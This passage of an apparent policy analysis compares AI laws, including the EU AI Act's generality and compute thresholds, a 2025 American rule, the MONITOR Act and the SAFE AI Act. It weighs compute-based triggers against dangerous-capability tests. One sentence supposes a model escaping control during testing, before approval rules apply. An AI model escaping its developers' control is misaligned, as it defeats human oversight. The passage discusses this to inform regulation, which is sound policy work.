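| EU AI Act | Generality, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Documentation, then testing, risk reduction and incident reports |

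The EU's law is the only one of these that explicitly depends on generality, and generality alone triggers only fairly light duties. Its stricter duties depend on the amount of computation used in training, as the 2025 American rule did. Computation is easy to measure before a model is tested, but it becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. Tests for dangerous abilities address people's concerns more directly, though they can miss abilities the testers did not think to look for. Regulators could sensibly use computation to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which models to restrict.

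Timing matters more for loss of control, because the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would come too late if a model escaped during testing. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could in principle notice the danger while the model was still inside the company. But Transformer reports that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and open models would probably have caught up with today's best closed ones well before then.
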